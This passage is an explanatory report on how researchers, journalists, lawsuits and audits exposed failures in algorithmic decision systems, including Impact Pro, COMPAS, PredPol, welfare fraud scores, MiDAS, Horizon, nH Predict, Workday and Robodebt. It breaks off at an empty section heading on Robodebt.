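At the hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program. Black patients at that score had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

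By contrast, costs hardly differed at the same score. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. So at the same level of spending, Black patients were usually sicker than White patients.

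The researchers trained new models on the same data to check whether the choice of target was the cause. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients ranked by a model that predicted cost, and 26.7% of the top 3% ranked by one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The flare-up model was somewhat worse at identifying the patients with the highest costs. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's.

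Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had picked the patients predicted to be sickest at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. Optum later told Undark that one health system had used the tool incorrectly and that the tool was not meant to help doctors make decisions about care. This appears to conflict with UnitedHealth's earlier statement, which also said the program found gaps in care for doctors and health systems to address.

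Obermeyer and colleagues report that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same bias, which also suggests that the problem was not purely local. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A revised model that predicted both health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

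In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. By then Optum was working with the researchers on a correction, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. The 84% figure comes from a trial on stored records, so it doesn't measure how many hospitals changed the score they used.

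### COMPAS and the fairness proof

COMPAS, a tool sold by a company then called Northpointe, rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The sheriff of Broward County, Florida, adopted it in 2008 to help decide whom to release before trial. Eight years later, in May 2016, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS.

Northpointe kept its calculations secret, but ProPublica could check the scores without them. It used a public records request to get the scores the county had given people in 2013 and 2014. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* describes how the reporters then matched names with court, jail and prison records to see who had been arrested again. This gave them scores and outcomes for more than 7,000 people.

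Of the people COMPAS rated likely to commit a violent crime, 20% were charged with one within two years. Of those it rated likely to commit any crime, 61% were arrested again. Its errors differed by race. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

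Northpointe disputed the conclusion using a different measure. Among the defendants COMPAS rated as medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were arrested again. The rating predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups, which Northpointe took as evidence that the score was unbiased.

Both sets of figures are correct, and they conflict because the base rates differed. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were arrested again. Take the earlier formula for positive predictive value, call that value $v$, and solve for the false positive rate:

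$$f = s\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}.$$

If a score had a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 60% for both groups, its false positive rate at Broward's base rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore remain even in a score that met Northpointe's definition of equal treatment.

Alexandra Chouldechova, who later tested the Allegheny tool, derived this relation in response to the dispute. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels. Call a score calibrated if, among people who get a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend, and so on at every level. Let $a$ be the average score of people who go on to reoffend and $b$ the average score of those who don't. These averages play the part of error rates. In a calibrated score, a group's average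 score equals its base rate $p$, so

$$pa + (1-p)b = p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b = p\,(1-a+b).$$

Suppose two groups have the same $a$ and the same $b$ but different base rates. The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, while $p$ on the right side differs, so both sides must be zero. Then $b=0$ and $a=1$, so the score gives 0 to everyone who won't reoffend and 1 to everyone who will. Any imperfect score must lack either calibration or equal average scores when base rates differ.

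The proof doesn't show which of the two a court should give up. It also doesn't justify using an inaccurate score, because as $v$ approaches 1, both groups' false positive rates and the difference between them shrink towards zero. The base rates here are rates of arrest, which may differ between groups for reasons other than crime.

ProPublica's dataset also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had applied a two-year cut-off only to people who were not arrested again. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of rearrest from 45% to 36% and changes the predictive values. It barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains. Other researchers could find the error because ProPublica had published its data.

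The story did not end the use of COMPAS. Northpointe took the name Equivant in 2017 and went on selling it.

### Crime predictions in Plainfield

PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, sold police departments software that predicted where and when crimes would happen. Journalists obtained millions of its predictions from an unsecured server. Gizmodo and The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, used them in 2021 to show that the software sent police disproportionately to poorer neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. The company called the data incomplete but accepted that the predictions appeared to come from its software.

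The files did not show whether the predictions were right. To check, The Markup needed a police department's crime reports, which it had for Plainfield, New Jersey. Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu published the results in October 2023 in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*. They checked 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018, and fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

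The analysis covered only predictions for places that officers did not then patrol. This excluded cases where a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime and made a correct prediction look wrong. Unreported crimes could still have affected the results, but they would have to vastly outnumber the reported ones for the software to have been accurate.

The software may have done better than chance even with a success rate below 1%. Each prediction covered a square about 500 feet wide, and Plainfield has room for roughly 670 of them. Few would have a robbery on any given day, so randomly chosen squares would also have a very low success rate. Even if the software did better than that, it may still have been useless to an officer deciding where to drive.

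A captain told The Markup that Plainfield's police had already dropped Geolitica's software because they had hardly used it, if at all. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired its engineers. The test came nearly five years after the last predictions it covered, too late to change anything in Plainfield, but it remains one of the few public checks of such software against crime reports.

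### Child welfare tools in Allegheny and Oregon

The Allegheny tool's developers disclosed in 2018 that leakage had inflated their accuracy figures. The county also gave data to outside researchers, who found further problems. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that a technical fault had caused the live system to miscalculate some scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although they couldn't see the correct figures. They had the caller's account and the family's history, and seem to have noticed when a score didn't fit them.

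*An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Sally Ho and Garance Burke, Associated Press, April 2022) reported Carnegie Mellon University research on a county's tool for screening reports of child neglect. The research covered calls between August 2016 and May 2018. The tool recommended a "mandatory" investigation for 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect and 20.8% of White children. Call workers disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time. If the county had followed the tool alone, the gap between the shares of Black and White children investigated would have been 20 percentage points. With the workers' decisions, it was 9 points.

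The county objected that the comparison was hypothetical, because its workers never follow the tool alone. The 20-point figure is hypothetical in that sense, but the tool's recommendations were real. They are not enough to determine whether the tool misjudged the children's risk. A tool that predicted removals from home equally well for both groups would still flag more Black children if the authorities removed more of them, and those removals may reflect bias. Finding out would require a measure of harm to children that didn't depend on the agency's decisions.

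Allegheny kept its tool, but Oregon dropped a similar one that it had used since 2018. A few weeks after the AP's story, Oregon's child welfare agency told staff that hotline workers would stop using the algorithm at the end of June 2022. The agency replaced it with a structured set of questions, which it said would lead to fairer decisions. The timing suggests that the reporting played a part, but the agency didn't say so. The AP's figures came from Pennsylvania, so Oregon abandoned its tool without any published demonstration that its own scores were wrong.

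### Fraud scores in Rotterdam and Sweden

Rotterdam began using a model in 2017 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year by their risk of breaking the rules. Those with the highest scores could be investigated and questioned about their homes, relationships and bank accounts. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that also covered Amsterdam's experiment, asked cities across Europe for details of how such systems worked. Most refused or sent only fragments. Rotterdam handed over the code, a list of 315 inputs and eventually the trained model. Its files also contained training data that the city hadn't meant to release.

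With a working copy, the reporters could invent a recipient, alter one detail and see how the score changed. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published the results in March 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise a person's score. Some inputs were caseworkers' personal impressions, such as a comment on the recipient's appearance.

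This kind of experiment shows directly what the model does with each input, but it is weaker evidence of how many innocent people the model sent to investigators. The labels in the training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations, so they depend on whom the city chose to investigate and what its staff counted as a violation.

Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after the city's auditors warned that it could produce biased results. City officials told the reporters they could not rule out bias. The reporters showed which groups this known risk affected and how.

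Sweden's Social Insurance Agency began using machine learning in 2013 to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefits for staying home with a sick child. It refused to explain how the system worked, saying fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had no model to test, so they got data that a government inspectorate had collected for its own study of the system, published in 2018.

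*Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024) analysed about 6,000 claims from 2017. The algorithm had picked most of them for investigation, but the agency had picked about 1,000 at random. Investigators checked both groups, so the random cases gave an estimate of how often different kinds of people made mistakes. The reporters found that the algorithm disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. It also wrongly flagged members of these groups more often than others.

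The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the system did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected that criticism. The agency responded similarly to the journalists, insisting that the system complied with Swedish law, and did not withdraw it when the story appeared. By then the data were seven years old. An agency that keeps its current model secret can always say the model has improved since the data were collected, and outsiders cannot check.

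### How outsiders obtained the data

The means of access largely determined which failures the investigators could prove.

| System | In use from | First public evidence of failure | How investigators got the data | What the data left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model | 2017 or 2018 | 2021 | Researchers worked at a hospital that used it | Effect on deaths |
| Impact Pro | 2013 or earlier | 2019 | A hospital shared its records | How many hospitals adopted a correction |
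| COMPAS in Broward County | 2008 | 2016 | Public records request | How the formula produced the scores |
| PredPol in Plainfield | 2018 or earlier | 2023 | Unsecured server, plus police crime reports | Results in other cities |
| Allegheny screening tool | 2016 | 2018 | The county shared data with researchers | True risk to children |
| Rotterdam fraud model | 2017 | 2021 | Freedom of information request | True rate of rule-breaking in each group |
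| Swedish benefits model | 2013 | 2018 | Data held by a government inspectorate | Behaviour of the current model |

Researchers can measure a system's error rates by matching its scores with outcomes, even when the formula is secret. ProPublica could show that COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and White defendants without knowing how it weighed any of its 137 questions, but could not show why. ProPublica reported that Northpointe had disclosed some of the factors it considered, including education and employment, but not how it calculated the scores.

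Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the disparity because they knew what the algorithm had been trained to predict and had a separate measure of health. If they had seen only scores and costs, they would have concluded that the algorithm treated the two groups alike. They could have found the disparity from scores and health records alone, but would have had to guess its cause.

With a copy of the model, the Rotterdam reporters could test it on combinations of characteristics that hardly ever occur in real records, without waiting to see what happened to anyone. But a model file contains no information about whether its predictions come true. The leaked Plainfield predictions had the same limitation until reporters compared them with the police reports.

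Some of these failures were very hard to notice in daily work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see sepsis alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge a model's accuracy across a whole population. A nurse may notice that many alerts are false. But the patients the model misses produce no alert, and to find them someone has to check the records of everyone who turned out to have sepsis. Similarly, a doctor looking at one Black patient's Impact Pro score had no reason to think that a White patient with the same score would be healthier.

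Each method also depended on something outsiders could not count on. The hospital studies needed a hospital's cooperation, and Plainfield's predictions became available through a security lapse. Records requests are the easiest method to repeat, but private employers and insurers usually have no duty to answer them, and Sweden's refusal shows that requests to public bodies can fail too. The known cases therefore come mostly from hospitals with research departments and governments with disclosure laws, and they are a poor guide to where failures occur.

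## What have lawsuits brought to light, and at what cost?

A court can order a company or agency to hand over records it would not give a journalist. But first, someone harmed by an AI system must bring a case and keep it going, often for years. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in use or in development. In 24, an owner gave up the algorithm in at least one place, usually by choice. When a court or government body forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. The researchers picked campaigns with plenty of public documents, so the study can't show how often such campaigns succeed.

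### From a harm to an expert's test

People can't sue over a system they don't know about. Suppose the benefits office from the first section wrongly stops a claimant's payments because of a fraud score. Her letter may say only that the payments have ended, so she may not learn that the score exists. Pittsburgh tried out a crime-prediction algorithm for over a year before the public heard of it, according to Johnson and colleagues, and rejected job applicants often get no explanation at all.

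She then needs a lawyer. A few thousand dollars in lost payments won't cover the fees, so she probably needs either a charity or union to pay them or a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

The defendant will ask the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides whether the law would give her a remedy. Her case can end here because she missed a deadline, because another law overrides her claim, or because she sued the vendor although the operator made the decision.

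If the case goes ahead, the two sides must give each other relevant documents, a process called discovery in the United States and disclosure in Britain. Vendors often object that the formula is a trade secret. A judge can overrule the objection, or let the claimant's lawyers and experts see the formula on condition that they keep it confidential. Confidential access helps the claimant, but other offices using the same program may learn nothing from it.

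Finally, an expert reruns the calculation, looks for errors and compares the scores with what happened to people. Many cases settle around this point, so no judge rules on what the expert found.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas pays for disabled people's home carers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses used to judge how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called RUGs, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire and set the hours for each group. Some people lost more than 20 hours of care a week. Johnson and colleagues report that one of them wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off, and that no state official could explain the cut.

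Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents poor clients for free, sued in federal court in 2016 and in state court in January 2017. Its lawyers learned during the litigation that the software vendor had left out a part of the algorithm dealing with diabetes. The program also mishandled cerebral palsy, giving hundreds of people the wrong number of hours.

A state judge struck the algorithm down in May 2018 because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the new rule. The ruling did not depend on any errors in the software. Arkansas stopped using RUGs about three years after introducing it. The state later paid $460,000 to settle with three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others whose care it had cut received no compensation.

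Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 it cut the budget of a man known in court papers as K.W. by more than $20,000, Courthouse News reported. K.W. has severe epilepsy and needs trained staff with him around the clock. The state called the formula a trade secret, but his lawyers argued that federal law required the state to let the public inspect it.

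The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued on January 18, 2012, and eventually represented about 4,000 people. Early in the case, the state had to reveal the formula, according to the ACLU of Idaho. The judge also blocked the cuts, restoring about $30 million of assistance a year, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. An appeals court upheld that order in 2015.

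Once experts had the formula and its data, they could examine how the state had built it. Ritchie Eppink, the lawyer for the ACLU of Idaho, told Stanley (2017) that the state had discarded about two thirds of its records because of entry errors and figures that made no sense, and had fitted the formula to the rest. In March 2016 the court held that the formula violated the constitutional right to due process because it produced arbitrary results for many people. Unlike the Arkansas judge, the Idaho court based its ruling partly on how well the formula worked.

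The parties submitted a settlement six months later. It required a new way of setting budgets, designed with an outside expert and with standards open to participants, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. Secrecy became an issue again. The state chose an assessment whose publisher did not want Medicaid recipients to see the manual, and in 2023 a judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including during appeals, "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reports. In 2024, twelve years after the suit began, the court appointed a special master, an outside official who helps carry out its orders, to work on the new system, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

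According to Johnson and colleagues, reaching the Idaho settlement took more than $40,000 for experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time, roughly a working year for one lawyer. At an illustrative $300 an hour, the total would be about $640,000. That is small beside $30 million a year, but the lawyers had to commit the time before knowing what they would find. A formula that wrongly cut the budgets of 40 people would take about as much expert work to examine as one that affected 4,000, and few lawyers could afford to take on the smaller case.

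### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud. The system compared what claimants told the agency with what employers reported. Employers reported wages by quarter, so MiDAS could spread a person's pay evenly across the quarter's weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and properly claimed benefits in March would appear to have hidden earnings that month. Australia's Robodebt scheme later produced similar errors by averaging yearly income.

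MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking. If no answer came within about ten days, the system could issue a fraud determination without an employee reviewing the case. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from wages and tax refunds.

Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency ended fully automatic findings that summer and, under pressure from the suit and politicians, began to review old cases. It found that 93% of the first 22,427 automatic findings it checked were wrong. Its fuller review, finished in 2017, covered October 2013 to August 2015.

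| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages imply about 44,000 wrong findings. The positive predictive value of the automatic findings was about 15%, close to the 14% in the invented benefits office. The error rate was lower when people were involved but still very high, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. The agency was checking its own work, so it had little reason to exaggerate the errors. The review did not cover fraud that MiDAS missed.

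The federal case settled in early 2017, and the state refunded about $21 million. People who wanted damages for the harm the accusations had caused them had to sue separately, in a case filed in state court in September 2015. Michigan argued that they had sued too late. It won on that point in 2017 but lost in the state's Supreme Court in 2019. It then argued that they could not claim damages from the state at all. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in July 2022, and three months later Michigan agreed to pay $20 million. By then the agency's figures had been public for more than five years. Most of the delay came from arguments over deadlines and the state's immunity, while hardly anyone still defended the accuracy of MiDAS.

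### Houston's secret teacher scores

Houston's school district began using value-added scores to evaluate teachers in the 2011–12 school year. These scores estimate how much a teacher contributed to pupils' test results, after allowing for the pupils' earlier results. The software company SAS calculated the scores with its EVAAS software and treated the equations and code as trade secrets, so even the district couldn't check the scores.

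Seven teachers and their union sued the district in 2014. In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith let their procedural due process claim go to trial because teachers who might lose their jobs over a score had no meaningful way to check it. The district had conceded that scores could be wrong. It had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, since recalculating one teacher's score meant rerunning the calculation for the whole district and might change everyone else's.

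The teachers had also argued that the scores were too inaccurate to use at all, but lost on that claim. Under American constitutional law, a government policy usually needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. Smith wrote that this loose standard permits blunt tools that may achieve only marginal results. A court can therefore find a score constitutional in principle without finding that it identifies bad teachers.

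Smith reasoned that if a public body makes important job decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and let the company keep its trade secrets. This avoids a long fight over source code and gives public bodies a reason to buy software that people can check, but nobody outside SAS learns whether the calculations were right.

In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers for as long as the teachers could not verify them, and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. SAS continued to sell EVAAS elsewhere.

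### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

From 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu that did not use AI. The subpostmasters who ran local branches had to pay the difference if their branch held less cash than Horizon showed. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded repayment or prosecuted the subpostmaster itself. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office had prosecuted about 700 of them.

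Until 2000, a prosecutor in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it was hard to satisfy and served little purpose. Courts went back to presuming that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

In an ordinary case this saves time, because an engineer doesn't have to vouch for every till receipt, but it could ruin a subpostmaster accused of theft. She had to point to a fault before the court would doubt the records, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults. The Post Office also told many subpostmasters that no one else was having trouble. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 without a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him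 to pay about £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. In 2016, a group led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office with money from a commercial litigation funder, and the group grew to 555 claimants. They sought Fujitsu's "known error log", a record of faults in Horizon and how to deal with them. The Post Office's lawyers at first called it a red herring. The log became central to the case because it let the claimants' expert connect specific bugs with shortfalls in branch accounts.

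In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs could create false shortfalls. He called the Post Office's insistence that the system was sound "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He also found that Fujitsu employees could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

The Post Office had settled days earlier for £57.75 million. Legal costs and the funder's share took about £46 million, which left roughly £21,000 for each claimant before later compensation schemes. The judgment mattered far more than the settlement because it gave the Court of Appeal grounds to quash 39 convictions in April 2021. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute. The presumption remained in force, and in January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change it.

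### nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business sold the health-needs score Impact Pro, is defending a lawsuit over a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. On July 1, 2019, a contractor called naviHealth began using it for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that offer public Medicare benefits. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth the following year.

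Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken's estate and others sued on November 14, 2023.

News reports and social media posts often say nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that the figure is the complaint's estimate of how often patients won when they appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, or two in every 1,000 refused care. The other 998 may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal, so the figure doesn't measure the error rate for their denials. Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed in 2023, so a high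 reversal rate is also poor evidence against this tool in particular.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians refuse coverage and that they do so without relying on the tool. It says that care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, and that they use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether the patient still qualifies.

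Potter points to internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. Both accounts could be true, because a physician could sign every refusal while the tool influenced which patients came up for review and when.

The court may never decide whether the predictions were accurate. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. They are based on the plans' written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the case depends mainly on who made them.

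That ruling also limited discovery. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated March 9, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over records of coordinators' pay and performance reviews, of government investigations, and of its own AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. It does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, which an expert would need to test the predictions, because the magistrate judge considered them irrelevant to a contract claim.

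UnitedHealth Group had nonetheless given the plaintiffs' lawyers more than 5,500 documents, nearly 55,000 pages, by early February 2026. The March order also allowed discovery from the period before July 2019, so the lawyers can compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the tool. The judge cited a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after the change. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company brought in naviHealth and its reviewers at the same time as the tool, so the rate alone can't show how much of the rise the tool caused.

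The two sides are still arguing over documents. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence that courts may not award damages based on prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had tried to withhold answers to requests for its pricing documents unless they consented to this defence. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs' motion to represent a class is due on December 31, 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Many of the patients will not live to see a trial. In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked to replace William Hull, a named plaintiff, with the executors of his estate, which would make four of the eight named plaintiffs estates.

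### Workday's applicant screening

Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed a discrimination charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in June 2021 and sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let a revised one proceed in July 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. Four other plaintiffs over 40 joined him, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and had almost always been rejected without an interview.

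In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed for a group, so that other applicants could learn of the case and join. More than 15,000 have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's November 10 reply that, for the great majority of them, there is no evidence its AI ever scored them. Employers choose whether to switch on the disputed features, and applicants can't see whether they did. The plaintiffs have reached discovery even though most of them can't show that the AI scored them, which a claimant would normally have to know at the start.

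The plaintiffs have also failed to get the two kinds of evidence that would most directly show whether the tools discriminate. One is Workday's own bias testing. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the testing, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the testing in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege.

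In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood conclude that the employers their law firm represents should run bias tests under the direction of lawyers. Keeping the tests confidential may encourage companies to look for problems they would otherwise avoid finding. But it also lets a company advertise that it tests its product while withholding a bad result from the people the product affects.

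The other evidence is the applicants' records. Under Workday's contracts, its customers own this data, so the magistrate judge found that Workday did not have enough control over it to be required to produce it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some employers that received subpoenas told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. The judge encouraged everyone involved to find a solution. Workday did have to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire staff.

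Workday's November filings show the effects of these gaps. The company argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, since the data obtained in discovery contains no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It adds that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence in Workday's favour, because people who join such a suit have mostly been rejected, and their experiences would look alike whether or not the software was biased. A proper test would need the employers' data to compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the feature on and off.

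The federal government is unlikely to fill the gap. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using the theory of disparate impact. Under that theory, a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. Private plaintiffs can still rely on it. Lin will hear arguments on March 9, 2027, about whether the applicants can sue as a class and whether the age group can stay together. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

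### What the judges decided

| System | First use | Suit filed | Main outcome | What the outcome turned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | 2016 | 2016 and 2017 | Struck down in 2018 | Public notice of a new rule |
| Idaho care budgets | 2011 or earlier | 2012 | Struck down in 2016 | Arbitrary results and unfair procedure |
| MiDAS | 2013 | 2015 | Settlements in 2017 and 2022 | Fair procedure, deadlines and the right to damages |
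| Houston teacher scores | 2011 | 2014 | Ruling and settlement in 2017 | Teachers' ability to check their scores |
| Horizon | 1999 | 2016 | Settlement and judgment in 2019 | Reliability of the software |
| nH Predict | 2019 | 2023 | Pending | Whether physicians made the decisions |
| Workday | 2020 or earlier | 2023 | Pending | Discrimination and the vendor's responsibility |

Only the Idaho and Horizon courts made important findings about how well a system worked. Judges usually decide the narrowest question that settles a dispute, and it is easier to establish that an agency failed to publish a rule than that its formula misjudged thousands of people. This can help plaintiffs, who may win without paying for a full statistical test. Johnson and colleagues note that the Dutch government had to stop using a system for predicting benefits fraud because a court found that it violated the right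 to privacy.

A procedural defect is also easier to repair than a bad formula. Soon after losing in May 2018, the Arkansas agency tried to reinstate its algorithm through an emergency rule, and the judge blocked it again. Other states that used similar software could learn from the ruling how to announce a new formula, but not whether their own formula was a good one.

Winning a lawsuit seldom undoes decisions already made using an algorithm. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who gave up an algorithm did not revisit the cases of people it had already assessed, though the Idaho settlement did guarantee people their original budgets.

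Lawyers and researchers can sometimes do the expert's work without going to court. When legal aid organisations in Missouri heard that the state planned a new formula for home care, they worked with outside researchers and home-care nurses. The nurses filled in the assessment for 1,200 patients so that the group could estimate how the formula would affect them before the state adopted it.

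## What have official audits and inquiries found?

Governments can examine an algorithm without waiting for an injured person to sue. Some laws require regular audits, which check a system against a stated standard whether or not anyone has complained. Permanent bodies such as ombudsmen, data protection authorities and public auditors can open an investigation when they see a reason to. After a scandal, a government or parliament may also set up a special inquiry with the power to demand documents and question witnesses.

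### How Robodebt created false debts

In July 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, began an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover money from people who had earned more than they reported. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The scheme instead took their annual income from tax records and averaged it over 26 fortnights (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). If the average was higher than the income someone had reported for a fortnight, the scheme treated them as having undeclared earnings.

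In this invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. It falls by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns above A$100 a fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income.

Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would be entitled to only A$50, so the scheme calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. It demands A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Someone who secretly earned A$1,000 every fortnight while claiming would have the same yearly income, so the tax figure can't show whether a claimant was honest.

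The method worked only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the later Royal Commission, wrote for Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The method used no machine learning, but like the health-needs score, it measured the wrong quantity.

Recipients had to prove the scheme wrong. It sent them a letter asking them to explain the difference, and if they did not send enough evidence, it treated the averages as their real income. The government could then take the money it said they owed from their benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Some cases went back to 2010–11, and many people struggled to get old payslips and bank statements.

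### The warnings before and during Robodebt

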